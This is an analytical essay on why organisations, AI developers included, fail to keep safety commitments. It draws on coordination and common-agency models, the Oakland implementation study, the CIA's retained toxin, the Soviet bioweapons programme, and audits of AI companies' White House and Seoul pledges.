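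Much safety work has a different structure. When several teams search independently for a dangerous capability, one competent team may be enough to find it, and extra teams help, as parallel teams did in the Polaris programme. Sometimes the outcome depends on how careful the typical team is rather than the least careful one. Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran a game that rewarded players according to their group's median effort, and groups settled on the first round's median, so early habits tended to last, whether good or bad.

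Other tasks need exactly one team to act. Crawford describes two drivers meeting at an intersection, each of whom can go or stop. They do well if they choose differently and badly if they choose the same. If nothing distinguishes their roles, the stable pattern in a large population is for half to go and half to stop, so half of all meetings turn out badly. A traffic light solves the problem by assigning the roles, even if the drivers are no more skilled. Two teams that each expect the other to report an incident to the regulator are in much the same position, and neither more information about the incident nor stronger motives would help them much.

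A company also differs from a laboratory group in ways that should make coordination easier. Its staff can talk to one another, although Weber notes that large laboratory groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. Their superiors can inspect each team's work and give orders. This kind of centralisation is a common remedy, but it has drawbacks. People can also choose whom to work with. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a game in which larger groups could earn more. When players could leave their groups and groups could merge, most communities ended up with large groups at the efficient outcome.

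Other differences make coordination harder for a company than for the students. The students knew the exact payoff formula and heard the lowest effort after every round. A company's managers get no such report and may discover the lowest level of care only after a theft. The students also all earned more when the minimum rose, whereas a company may reward one team for launching on time and another for preventing harm. Those teams no longer share a goal, so the minimum-effort game doesn't describe them well.

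We therefore cannot estimate from the laboratory results how often AI developers fail to coordinate. The results do show that a shared goal is not enough to ensure coordination, and that success is harder to expect when more teams must all do good work.

### One agent with two superiors

In common agency, one agent answers to several principals who want different things. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) distinguish arrangements that the principals choose, as when manufacturers share a sales agent, from "intrinsic" common agency, in which someone holds the right to make a decision that affects several others. Public bodies are often intrinsic common agents, because a legislature has given several committees or ministries a say over their work.

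Avinash Dixit's *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) uses common agency to explain why bodies that answer to several principals tend to have weak incentives. For example, a government laboratory might answer to a security ministry, which wants it to find dangers in new products, and to a trade ministry, which wants it to help exporters. Each unit of work is worth $1 to the ministry that wants it and nothing to the other.

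Let p be the total reward that the staff receive for each unit of measured results on one task. Three assumptions complete the example:

- Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Doing t units costs the staff ½t², so they work up to the point where t = p.
- The ministries cannot see effort, only results, which depend partly on luck. A larger reward makes the staff's income riskier, and they dislike this risk as much as losing ½p².
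- Each ministry can also adjust a fixed payment, so it keeps whatever gain it and the staff can make between them.

If one employer is in charge of both tasks and pays the staff p dollars a unit, the gain from each task is the value of the work minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk, or p − ½p² − ½p² = p − p². This is largest at p = ½, so a single employer would pay 50 cents a unit.

When the ministries set their rewards separately, the security ministry pays s for each unit of the search for dangers. The trade ministry gets no benefit from this search, but it can deduct from what the staff earn by it. Together, the trade ministry and the staff gain s·p − p², which is largest at p = s/2, so the trade ministry takes back half of what the security ministry pays. It profits because the staff now bear less risk and will accept a smaller fixed payment, while the loss of findings falls entirely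 on the security ministry.

The security ministry has to allow for that deduction. If d is the amount deducted, it and the staff together gain (1 − d)·p − p², which is largest at p = (1 − d)/2. But d and p are both equal to s/2, so

s/2 = (1 − s/2)/2, and therefore s = 2/3

The security ministry offers 67 cents a unit, the trade ministry takes back 33, and the staff keep 33 cents instead of 50. The same thing happens to the work for exporters, with the ministries' roles reversed. Effort on both tasks falls by a third, even though each ministry offers more for its own task than a single employer would. With three ministries and three tasks, the staff would keep only 25 cents a unit.

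In this example, work on one task does not interfere with the other, but it usually does because staff have limited hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that rewards direct attention among tasks as well as encouraging effort. A ministry therefore has a further reason to discourage work for its rival, since it gets some of the freed hours for itself.

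Ministries rarely pay by the unit or fine good work, but they can reward and penalise it in other ways. A trade minister, for example, might complain that a laboratory's warnings frighten buyers, and trim its budget after each one. If the laboratory also answers to a ministry that values the warnings, its staff learn that a serious finding brings praise from one ministry and trouble from the other. They will probably do tolerable work for both rather than defy either, with reports that arrive late and avoid firm conclusions. If such a laboratory had promised to examine every new AI model thoroughly, it might carry out every examination and still produce little of use.

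Having two principals does not by itself weaken incentives. In the example, if neither ministry could change the reward for the other's task, the deduction would disappear and each would pay 50 cents. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, prove that the agent chooses an efficient action when everyone has complete information and each principal's offers truthfully reflect how much it values each result. Incentives in the laboratory are weak because it combines several principals with effort they cannot see and luck that the staff must bear. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a contingent monitoring scheme that could restore stronger incentives even when effort is hidden and principals disagree, provided the agent's risk aversion falls quickly enough as its wealth rises.

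Weak incentives may also be better than strong incentives to do the wrong thing. A laboratory that answered only to the trade ministry would work hard at a clear aim but have little reason to look for dangers. Legislators who distrust both ministries might reasonably prefer the slower laboratory.

### Attending to goals in turn

An organisation can pursue conflicting goals at different times. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March observed that firms rarely rank their goals consistently. For example, a sales department asks for special orders and quick delivery, while a production department asks for long, steady runs. Managers attend to customers for a while, then turn to production costs when those become a problem. Cyert and March called this sequential attention to goals. Because managers do not consider the two demands together, they may never notice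 the conflict.

The practice works best when a firm has slack, Cyert and March's term for more money or time than it needs. For example, a factory with spare stock in a warehouse can keep its production runs steady while the sales department fills an unusual order. When money is short, or both demands fall due on the same day, managers can no longer put one off.

Safety commitments are exposed to this problem because people usually make them at one time and have to keep them at another. Executives who have just dealt with an embarrassing incident may be thinking mostly about safety and sincerely promise outside testers thirty days with every new model. By the time the next model is ready, a competitor has released a better one and the same executives are thinking mostly about speed. They may give the testers less time without ever deciding to abandon the promise, which stays on the company's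 website, and they may sincerely cite it again after another incident.

Sequential attention differs from a change of mind, but the two can be hard to distinguish from outside. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of policy revisions, safety incidents and rivals' releases, which could reveal a swing back and forth between goals. But unified leaders who weighed both goals every time might produce the same swing as circumstances changed. The records of the later decision would be better evidence. If they include the promise and a reason for setting it aside, the leaders probably made a choice. If they omit the promise, sequential attention is more likely, although the leaders may have thought it wiser not to write their reasons down.

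### Cheese and saturated fat at the Department of Agriculture

The US Department of Agriculture has pursued conflicting goals at the same time. In 2010 it was advising Americans to eat less saturated fat, of which cheese is a major source. It also oversaw Dairy Management, a non-profit that promotes dairy products and is funded largely by a compulsory fee on dairy farmers.

Moss (2010), in *While Warning About Fat, U.S. Pushes Cheese Sales*, reported in the New York Times that Dairy Management had helped Domino's Pizza develop a line with 40 per cent more cheese. The chain's domestic sales had fallen, and its pizzas had tied for the worst taste in a survey of customers. Dairy Management also paid for a $12 million marketing campaign, according to Maclean's' *U.S. pushes cheese sales while warning about saturated fat*. One slice of these pizzas held two-thirds of the daily limit of saturated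 fat, according to a New York Times calculation repeated by the trade publication Dairy Herd Management in *New York Times Takes on Dairy’s Cheese Campaign*. A 2002 promotion with Pizza Hut had reportedly sold an additional 102 million pounds of cheese, according to a commentary on the sociology website The Society Pages (2010).

The department's nutrition advice had helped create the need for this campaign. According to Maclean's, government warnings had persuaded people to buy low-fat milk, which left the industry with a surplus of whole milk and milk fat. Cheese is one way to sell that fat, so to the extent that the campaign worked, people who had switched to low-fat milk could end up eating the fat on pizza instead.

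The department approved Dairy Management's contracts with the fast-food chains, so ignorance cannot explain the contradiction. Two laws explain much of it. The Dairy Production Stabilization Act of 1983 set up the fee and a national programme to expand the market for dairy products. A 1990 statute requires the department, together with the Department of Health and Human Services, to publish dietary guidelines at least every five years that reflect current science. Officials would have disobeyed Congress if they had refused to run the dairy programme or left saturated fat out of the guidelines to please farmers.

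But neither law required a pizza with 40 per cent more cheese. The 1983 act covers dairy products in general, and the department could have used its power of approval to favour low-fat ones. Farmers with milk fat to sell would have objected, since they were paying for the promotion, but their objection would not have made the cheese campaign a legal duty. New Hope Network's *Dairy Management campaign gives new meaning to the phrase ‘government cheese’* reports the department's defence that cheese can be part of a healthy diet in moderation. That is true, and it makes the two messages logically compatible, but it is a poor defence of a product whose selling point is extra cheese. Although Congress caused the conflict between the two programmes, the department was responsible for approving this campaign.

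The case also shows a limit of the common agency model. The department gave the two tasks to separate units with separate money rather than doing both half-heartedly, and the promoters, at least, pursued theirs with energy. Splitting the work this way spares staff from serving two masters, but no one below the secretary of agriculture has the job of weighing one result against the other. The Society Pages observed that in such a divided body the side that wants to sell more almost always has more money.

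Courts may nevertheless treat the whole arrangement as one speaker. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), a case about the similar beef programme, the Supreme Court held that the advertising was the government's own speech because federal officials controlled the message. A reader of the dietary guidelines would have made the same assumption and could have been misled. The guidelines were good evidence of what the government's nutrition experts believed about saturated fat, but poor evidence of whether the department's activities, taken together, would lead Americans to eat less of it. The same caution applies when US agencies with different legal duties disagree about AI. If a secretary of agriculture had promised in 2010 to reduce the country's consumption of saturated fat, he could have kept the promise only by restraining a programme that Congress had told him to run.

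## How a decision weakens on its way to being carried out

A decision can fail even when every unit involved supports it and no rival programme conflicts with it. Somebody has to turn it into a budget, a contract and a piece of work, and each of these usually needs another person's consent.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky followed one such decision from Washington to California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, promised the city of Oakland about $23 million to reduce unemployment among minorities. Most of the money was for public works at the port, chiefly a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. The EDA hoped that private firms would use the new buildings, expand and hire minority workers, creating about 3,000 jobs.

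According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later article on the case, the money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict. Yet three years after the announcement, the EDA had spent only about $3 million, mainly on a freeway overpass and architects' fees. Pressman and Wildavsky described the causes as "of a prosaic and everyday character", and found no villain or dramatic quarrel behind them.

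To show how ordinary causes could do so much damage, Pressman and Wildavsky went back over the project's history and listed 30 points at which somebody had to make a decision before work could continue. Many of these decisions needed more than one participant to agree. The participants included the EDA's offices, the port, the airline that wanted the hangar, federal auditors and the Navy, which had an airfield nearby. Counting each agreement separately, they arrived at 70 clearance points, meaning steps at which a person or unit must agree or act before a decision can proceed.

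Hardly any of the participants on the list opposed jobs for the unemployed. But participants can share an aim and still delay it, because they have other projects to finish first, follow different legal procedures or lack the power to act on their agreement.

If each clearance succeeds with probability p, and no clearance affects any other, the chance that all n of them succeed is

P = pⁿ

If a decision needs 70 independent clearances and each has a 90 per cent chance of being granted, the chance that all of them are granted is about 0.06 per cent. That chance rises to about 3 per cent if each clearance has a 95 per cent chance, and to about 49 per cent if each has a 99 per cent chance. Even at 95 per cent, failure is more likely than success once a decision needs fourteen clearances.

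The formula behind these figures implies that almost no federal programme would start, because most need many agreements, yet many do start. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the model and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, and that nobody had an empirical basis for the probabilities. The formula is still useful for showing how quickly small doubts add up, but not for forecasting.

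### Second attempts

The weakest assumption is that each participant answers once and a single refusal ends the matter. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, pointed out that people who want a programme to succeed can ask again. The formula for parallel teams, as in the Polaris programme, also covers k independent attempts at one step:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each clearance has a 90 per cent chance of being granted on one attempt, a second attempt raises that chance to 99 per cent and a third raises it to 99.9 per cent. The chance of getting all 70 clearances then rises from 0.06 per cent to 49 per cent with two attempts at each, and to 93 per cent with three.

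Bowen also described tactics that change the number of steps or the links between them. A programme's supporters can package several clearances into one decision. If each of ten packages has a 90 per cent chance of approval, the chance that all ten are approved is 35 per cent, although a large package may be harder to approve than a small request. Supporters can also cut the policy down so that it needs fewer agreements, or start a bandwagon, in which each agreement makes the next more likely. If the first participant agrees with probability 0.90, and each of the other 69 agrees with probability 0.999 after seeing that everyone before them has agreed, the overall chance is 84 per cent.

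Bowen's reply makes success look much more likely, but a second attempt is not independent of the first. An airfield that objects to tall cranes in June will probably object again in July. Repeated attempts also take time. If 70 clearances must be obtained one after another, each attempt takes two weeks and nine in ten attempts succeed, the work takes about 78 attempts, or three years. A port can probably wait that long for a terminal, but a promise to test an AI model before its release has failed if the test is ready a month after the release.

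### Eight steps for one safety commitment

Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for a dangerous capability and to hold back any model that has not passed. At least eight things must go right for the developer to keep that promise.

| Step | How it can fail | Is a second attempt possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner named | Each team assumes that another has the job | Yes |
| Budget approved | The finance department defers the request | Yes |
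| Staff assigned | A manager moves the tester to another project | Yes |
| Test built | The test measures the wrong thing | Yes, if somebody reviews it |
| Test run | The model arrives too late for a full test | Only before the launch |
| Result reported | The summary leaves out a doubtful result | Only before the launch |
| Release held | The model goes on sale without a pass | Usually not |
| Exception refused | An executive lets this one model through | Usually not |

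If each of the eight steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. Allowing one retry at each step raises each step's chance to 99.75 per cent and the overall chance to about 98 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, as they were in the Oakland study, and no one has measured them for any AI developer.

The last two steps rarely allow a retry. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but by then customers have used it, and if the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. An executive who has granted an exception for a launch cannot usefully refuse it the following week. If the first six steps allow one retry and these two allow none, the overall chance is about 0.89, and most of the remaining risk lies in the last two steps. These steps also come when a launch date is close and refusal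 is most expensive, so 95 per cent may be too high for them. At 80 per cent each, the overall chance falls to 0.63, lower than with no retries and 95 per cent at every step. If nobody can reliably stop a launch, a company could therefore spend heavily on its testing team and still be unlikely to keep its promise.

A retry also depends on somebody noticing that the first attempt failed. Let d be the chance that somebody does. With one possible retry, a step then succeeds with probability

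p + (1 − p) · d · p

With p at 0.95 and a retry available at all eight steps, the overall chance of success is 0.98 if somebody notices every failure, 0.81 if somebody notices half of them, and 0.66 if nobody notices any. In the last case, the company is no better off than if retries were impossible. The people at the top may still believe that everything went well, because they haven't heard of any failures.

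In Oakland, anyone could visit the port and see that there was no hangar. Failure to carry out a decision is much harder to see when the decision is to destroy something or to stop an activity.

### The toxins the CIA kept

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. On 14 February 1970 the White House extended the renunciation to toxins (poisons that living organisms produce) and announced that the president had ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and of any stocks not needed for defensive research. Five years later the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in one of its storerooms. In September 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church questioned the officials involved, and the record appears in its *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976).

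The toxin came from a joint project between the CIA and the Army. Since 1952, an Army unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland had done research for the CIA and kept a stockpile for it. Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about this work, and they wrote little down.

Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, knew what President Nixon wanted. He told the Church Committee that he had attended the meeting early in the president's term where Nixon announced a review of the subject. He and the secretary of defence also received memoranda from the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy. One of them, dated 20 February 1970, renounced stockpiles of toxins for operational use, whether made by biological processes or by chemical synthesis.

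Nathan Gordon, the chemist who ran the CIA branch responsible for the stockpile, never saw this memorandum. The Church Committee's counsel recalled Helms's testimony that it was too secret to show to junior employees, even those who worked on biological warfare. Gordon learned of the president's decisions from the newspapers and then asked the CIA's administrative staff for copies of the press releases. At the Defense Department, by contrast, officials had explained the memorandum's contents to Edward Schantz, a scientist, who had no doubt that it covered shellfish toxin.

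Three managers stood between Gordon and Helms: the deputy head of the Technical Services Division; its head, Sidney Gottlieb; and Thomas Karamessines, the deputy director for plans. In February 1970 Gordon drafted a memorandum for Karamessines to send to Helms, with the option of moving the stockpile to a private laboratory in Baltimore for up to $75,000 a year. By Gordon's account, Gottlieb decided not to send it and to end the project instead. Gordon went to Fort Detrick and told the Army it could do as it liked with the CIA's stock.

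Gordon testified that some days later the Army's project officer telephoned to ask whether the CIA wanted to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin before he put the stock on the list for destruction. Gordon consulted his own project officer and a technical adviser, and the three accepted the offer. The toxin stayed in a freezer in the CIA's storeroom from then on, and none of them told a superior.

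### Who had ordered what

The witnesses disagreed about whether anyone had told Gordon to have the toxin destroyed. Helms and Karamessines recalled clear instructions that the Army should destroy the CIA's stockpile. Gordon swore that he had received no such order. William Colby, CIA director since 1973, gave the Church Committee a third version, based on his agency's interviews. In this version, the toxin had already moved to the CIA when Gordon's chief told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the agency's materials. Gordon passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, which was no longer at Fort Detrick.

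No written order survives, and each witness had a reason to remember events as he did. Helms and Karamessines would have looked negligent if they had given no instruction, and Gordon would have looked insubordinate if he had received one. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that the order should apparently have gone from Helms to Gordon through Gottlieb. Gottlieb had warned the committee that he might refuse to answer questions, and he had destroyed some of his division's records before he retired.

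Gordon defended his decision on two grounds. He and his colleagues regarded shellfish toxin as a chemical, and the president had not banned chemical weapons. They also believed the order applied only to the Defense Department's military programmes. The first argument is weak, because the White House had issued the February announcement precisely to settle the status of toxins, and had included those made by chemical synthesis. The second is a little better, because the press release did refer to "military programs" and Gordon had not seen the memorandum addressed to his own director.

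Gordon's draft memorandum counts against both arguments, because it cited the president's decision on toxins and listed shellfish poison among the stocks at stake. When Senator Huddleston put this to him, Gordon replied that he and his colleagues had later "rethought the question". Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal inquiry, gave the simpler explanation that the chemists knew how hard the toxin was to extract and could not bear to see it destroyed.

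Ignorance therefore explains only part of what happened. Gordon knew enough to see that the toxin raised a question, and he answered it himself instead of asking Helms. But the secrecy around the memorandum made this easier, because no one had given him a text that plainly applied to the CIA. Senator Mondale asked whether a superior might have privately told the staff to ignore the public order. Stevens had found no evidence of this, which doesn't rule it out because there were so few records. But Gordon had a strong incentive to mention such an instruction and did not.

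### Five years without a count

Senator Church asked Colby whether anyone had counted the stock or checked that the Army had destroyed it. "Apparently not, sir," Colby replied. CIA managers had assumed that all the material was at Fort Detrick and that the Army would deal with it.

According to Senator Mathias, Army staff destroyed their own stocks of the agents and then repeated the procedure three or four times, much of it in public, to convince Americans and other governments. Neither repeating the procedure nor checking the inventory would have revealed what had left the building. Gordon had noted in his draft that the CIA's stockpile was missing from Fort Detrick's list. Robert Andrews, a Defense Department official, told the Church Committee that the department had first asked for an inventory of biological agents on 9 January 1970, five weeks before the president's order on toxins.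 He confirmed that no inventory showed the 11 grams.

More than half of the 11 grams had never belonged to the CIA. Gordon thought he was accepting 5 grams and did not open the containers. He later inferred that the Army unit had added its own supply, but Colby could not say where the extra grams had come from. If Gordon was right, employees of two organisations evaded the same order, and neither organisation's leaders found out. In January 1973 a committee of the National Security Council told the president that the disposal of biological weapons was "virtually complete".

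The toxin came to light because the CIA's leaders, from 1973, repeatedly told staff to report any past activity that might be questionable. The first requests did not uncover it. In late April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the agency's work at Fort Detrick. When Stevens first asked about it, people who knew the project stressed parts of it that turned out not to matter, and he did not press them. A search of the storeroom on 20 May turned up the containers. The officer responsible for the project in 1970 said he could not remember how they had got there.

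Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time. He may have been right, since one case cannot show how often such things happen, but neither he nor anyone else could know. When Senator Hart asked whether other poisons might be in other vaults, Colby said he could not be absolutely sure.

Nothing in the hearings suggests that Nixon wanted the CIA to keep the toxin. The Soviet weapons programme, by contrast, continued with the leadership's approval after Moscow had signed a treaty against such weapons. A foreign government could have correctly judged Nixon sincere and still been wrong to conclude that the United States had destroyed all the stocks he had ordered destroyed. The same mistake is possible with any promise to get rid of something or leave it unused, such as a developer's promise to delete a dataset or to keep a risky model away from customers. If a team quietly keeps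 a copy, the chief executive sees the same thing she would have seen if the team had obeyed.

A simple check might have been enough in 1970. Gordon testified that if Helms had ordered a search for biological agents, he would very likely have searched the storeroom, and would have been "a darned fool" not to. Helms could have sent every branch a written order to search its own premises that listed the substances covered and required a signed reply. Gordon could still have lied in his reply, which is one reason to have outsiders verify such claims. But he could not have decided for himself that the order did not apply to him, and he would have had to sign any false answer.

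## How statements and practice come to be separated

No one at the top of the American government had anything to gain from 11 grams of toxin in a CIA storeroom. In other cases, an institution's leaders benefit when its work does not match its statements, so they have little reason to correct the mismatch. Research on decoupling began with this possibility.

### Outside approval and inside demands

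Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so much formal structure if it controls so little. Researchers who observed organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules, that decisions were not carried out and that evaluation was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the standard theory, which held that organisations create offices, programmes and written rules because these coordinate work efficiently.

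Meyer and Rowan argue that outsiders reward organisations for having what people believe a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a research unit. They call these shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether following them improves results. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, the outside acceptance that brings it money and support, and has a defence against accusations of negligence. Meyer and Rowan list safety among the issues that have brought new programmes and professions into organisations in this way.

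Suppose an AI developer opens a safety office because customers and investors expect one, while its product teams have to meet launch dates. Inspecting every launch would either slow the launches down or put breaches of the company's own policy on record. If the office inspects nothing, the products ship on time and customers still see a safety office. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations in this position reduce internal coordination and inspection, and rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that qualified people are doing what their job titles imply.

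On this account, fragmentation causes the commitment to fail but is also partly a result of it, because the commitment gives managers a reason to leave the safety office and the product teams unconnected. The paper is theoretical, though, and missing inspections can have more ordinary causes, such as a small budget. Managers' responses to an offer of inexpensive inspections would help to tell these explanations apart.

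*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that AI ethics statements from many countries and institutions list much the same principles, including fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this if outsiders everywhere reward the same words, but a simpler possible explanation is that the principles are sensible. Agreement on principles is therefore weak evidence about practice. A commitment is genuine, rather than "ethics washing" (the use of ethical language for show), if the principles become part of regular work.

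Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, extended the argument in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). He treated talk, decisions and actions as separate outputs that can each satisfy a different audience. A city council, for example, might praise clean air in speeches to satisfy environmentalists, adopt a tram plan for commuters and spend the year's money on a road for hauliers. In Brunsson's account, organisations can serve conflicting goals at the same time, whereas Cyert and March's firms attended to them one after another. He used "hypocrisy" descriptively, not as an insult, because a council that had to be consistent might have nothing to offer some of its citizens.

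Brunsson later went further and argued that talk in favour of an action can make that action less likely. People who have won a promise may stop pressing for the action they were promised. If he is right, a safety commitment made at the height of public concern could reduce the pressure that would have forced a company to act.

### Tests that happen and achieve little

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that a gap between means and ends has become more common and more important than the gap between policy and practice, on which most research had mistakenly focused. A company has a means-ends gap when it runs the tests it promised but they do not make anyone safer, and a policy-practice gap when it does not run them.

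*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) summarises an argument that outside scrutiny leads organisations to carry out policies whether or not they work. On this account, pressure for transparency makes an unimplemented policy look like a moral failure, so having the policy on paper no longer brings legitimacy. This outcome is most likely where results are hard to measure, where insiders champion an outside cause and where the organisation faces fragmented expectations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* judges AI ethics a good candidate on these grounds.

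AI safety testing has the same weakness. Ren and colleagues point out that a model's results on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can vary significantly with how the tester words the prompts. Benchmarks may also miss important kinds of error. A developer could therefore run every test it promised, report the results honestly and still release a dangerous model. An auditor who checked only whether the tests had taken place would find nothing wrong.

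Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations cannot tell whether their methods work, they will keep adding internal structure, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals. A company that revises its safety framework every few months may therefore be learning, or it may be doing so because nobody can tell whether the last version worked.

### A treaty and a secret programme

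Decoupling can develop without a plan, as when a press office answers journalists, a product team answers customers, and nobody compares the answers. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an extreme case of deliberate decoupling.

The Soviet foreign ministry helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described the government's internal discussions in his memoir, *Breaking with Moscow* (1985). By his account, the political leaders wanted the treaty for its propaganda value, while the military leaders wanted to keep their weapons but told the diplomats to sign anyway, since nobody would know without international inspections. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved.

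Shevchenko was a single witness who wrote after defecting, but the programme's later growth supports his account. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) is the most detailed history. The defence ministry had its own laboratories under its Fifteenth Directorate. Soon after signing the convention, the leadership also set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for a civilian biotechnology enterprise but worked for the defence ministry. The health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences contributed institutes too.

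Few people could see the whole Soviet biological weapons programme. Some employees heard that their work was civilian, and others that it was for defence against foreign germ weapons. Most of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad seem to have known little about the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The city's doctors treated the victims without learning where the disease had come from, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. How much Mikhail Gorbachev knew when he took power in 1985 is still in dispute. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

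The Soviet leaders deliberately kept their diplomats ignorant, though the result may look like structural secrecy. The programme could not have been an accident. Unlike the CIA's storage of its toxin, it had the leadership's approval, a large budget, tens of thousands of staff and prepared cover stories, and it lasted for about two decades after the signature.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were also cheating. Such beliefs may explain why people inside the programme rarely objected, but the Soviet promise was still false.

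### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

Nothing comparable has come to light at an AI company, and outsiders can check most AI commitments only against the companies' own documents. In 2023 fifteen companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen had disclosed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. Two researchers scored each one independently and agreed on 363, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

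The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they had no such models |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities |
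| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
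| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | The figure depends on how Palantir scored |

The study's headline average for weight security is 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero. This counts Palantir as a zero, although the study's detailed table gives it full marks. With full marks for Palantir, the average is 23 per cent and ten companies score zero. Weight security has the lowest of the eight averages either way.

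A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and does not prove that a company broke its promise. They used only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some of the sixteen companies develop few models of their own.

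The wording of the commitments is another difficulty. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that built no such model may have had no obligations under some of these commitments, yet Wang and colleagues scored each company on its leading model at the end of 2024.

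A point does not prove that a company kept its promise either. The commitment to protect children is so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point by working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores on information sharing come closest to the pattern that Meyer and Rowan describe. All sixteen companies had joined a forum for sharing information, seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks, and two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Joining a forum is easier and more visible than sharing uncomfortable findings. But private sharing leaves fewer public traces, so some of the drop from sixteen to two may reflect what the researchers could see rather than what the companies did.

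### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise is easier for outsiders to check. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), lists red-team testing and security for model weights among the companies' other pledges. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories must also set thresholds for intolerable risk, and they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

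The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter conduct by technology companies, graded the sixteen companies when the deadline passed. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. It also judged the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

An update to the UK government's official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added signatories three days before the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, counts four later signatories and twelve companies with published policies. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency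 Preparedness in China*.

The absence of a public framework is evidence of a breach, because a company cannot publish one in secret the way it can guard its weights. It is still unclear what counts as a framework, since a later evaluation names only six companies that had failed to publish and does not mention IBM or Samsung, the other two signatories.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to keep. In Brunsson's terms, the framework is talk, or at most a decision. A company takes the promised action only when it holds back a model it would otherwise have sold.

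### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is that later evaluation. Researchers at SaferAI scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. These four areas have equal weight.

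In the version revised in 2026, overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. OpenAI scored 33 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from missing commitments that at least one competitor has already written down. However, the standard is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. They adapted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

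Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Far fewer described who would check that the procedure was followed. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this combination of detailed procedures and little inspection. But a company may employ auditors its framework does not mention.

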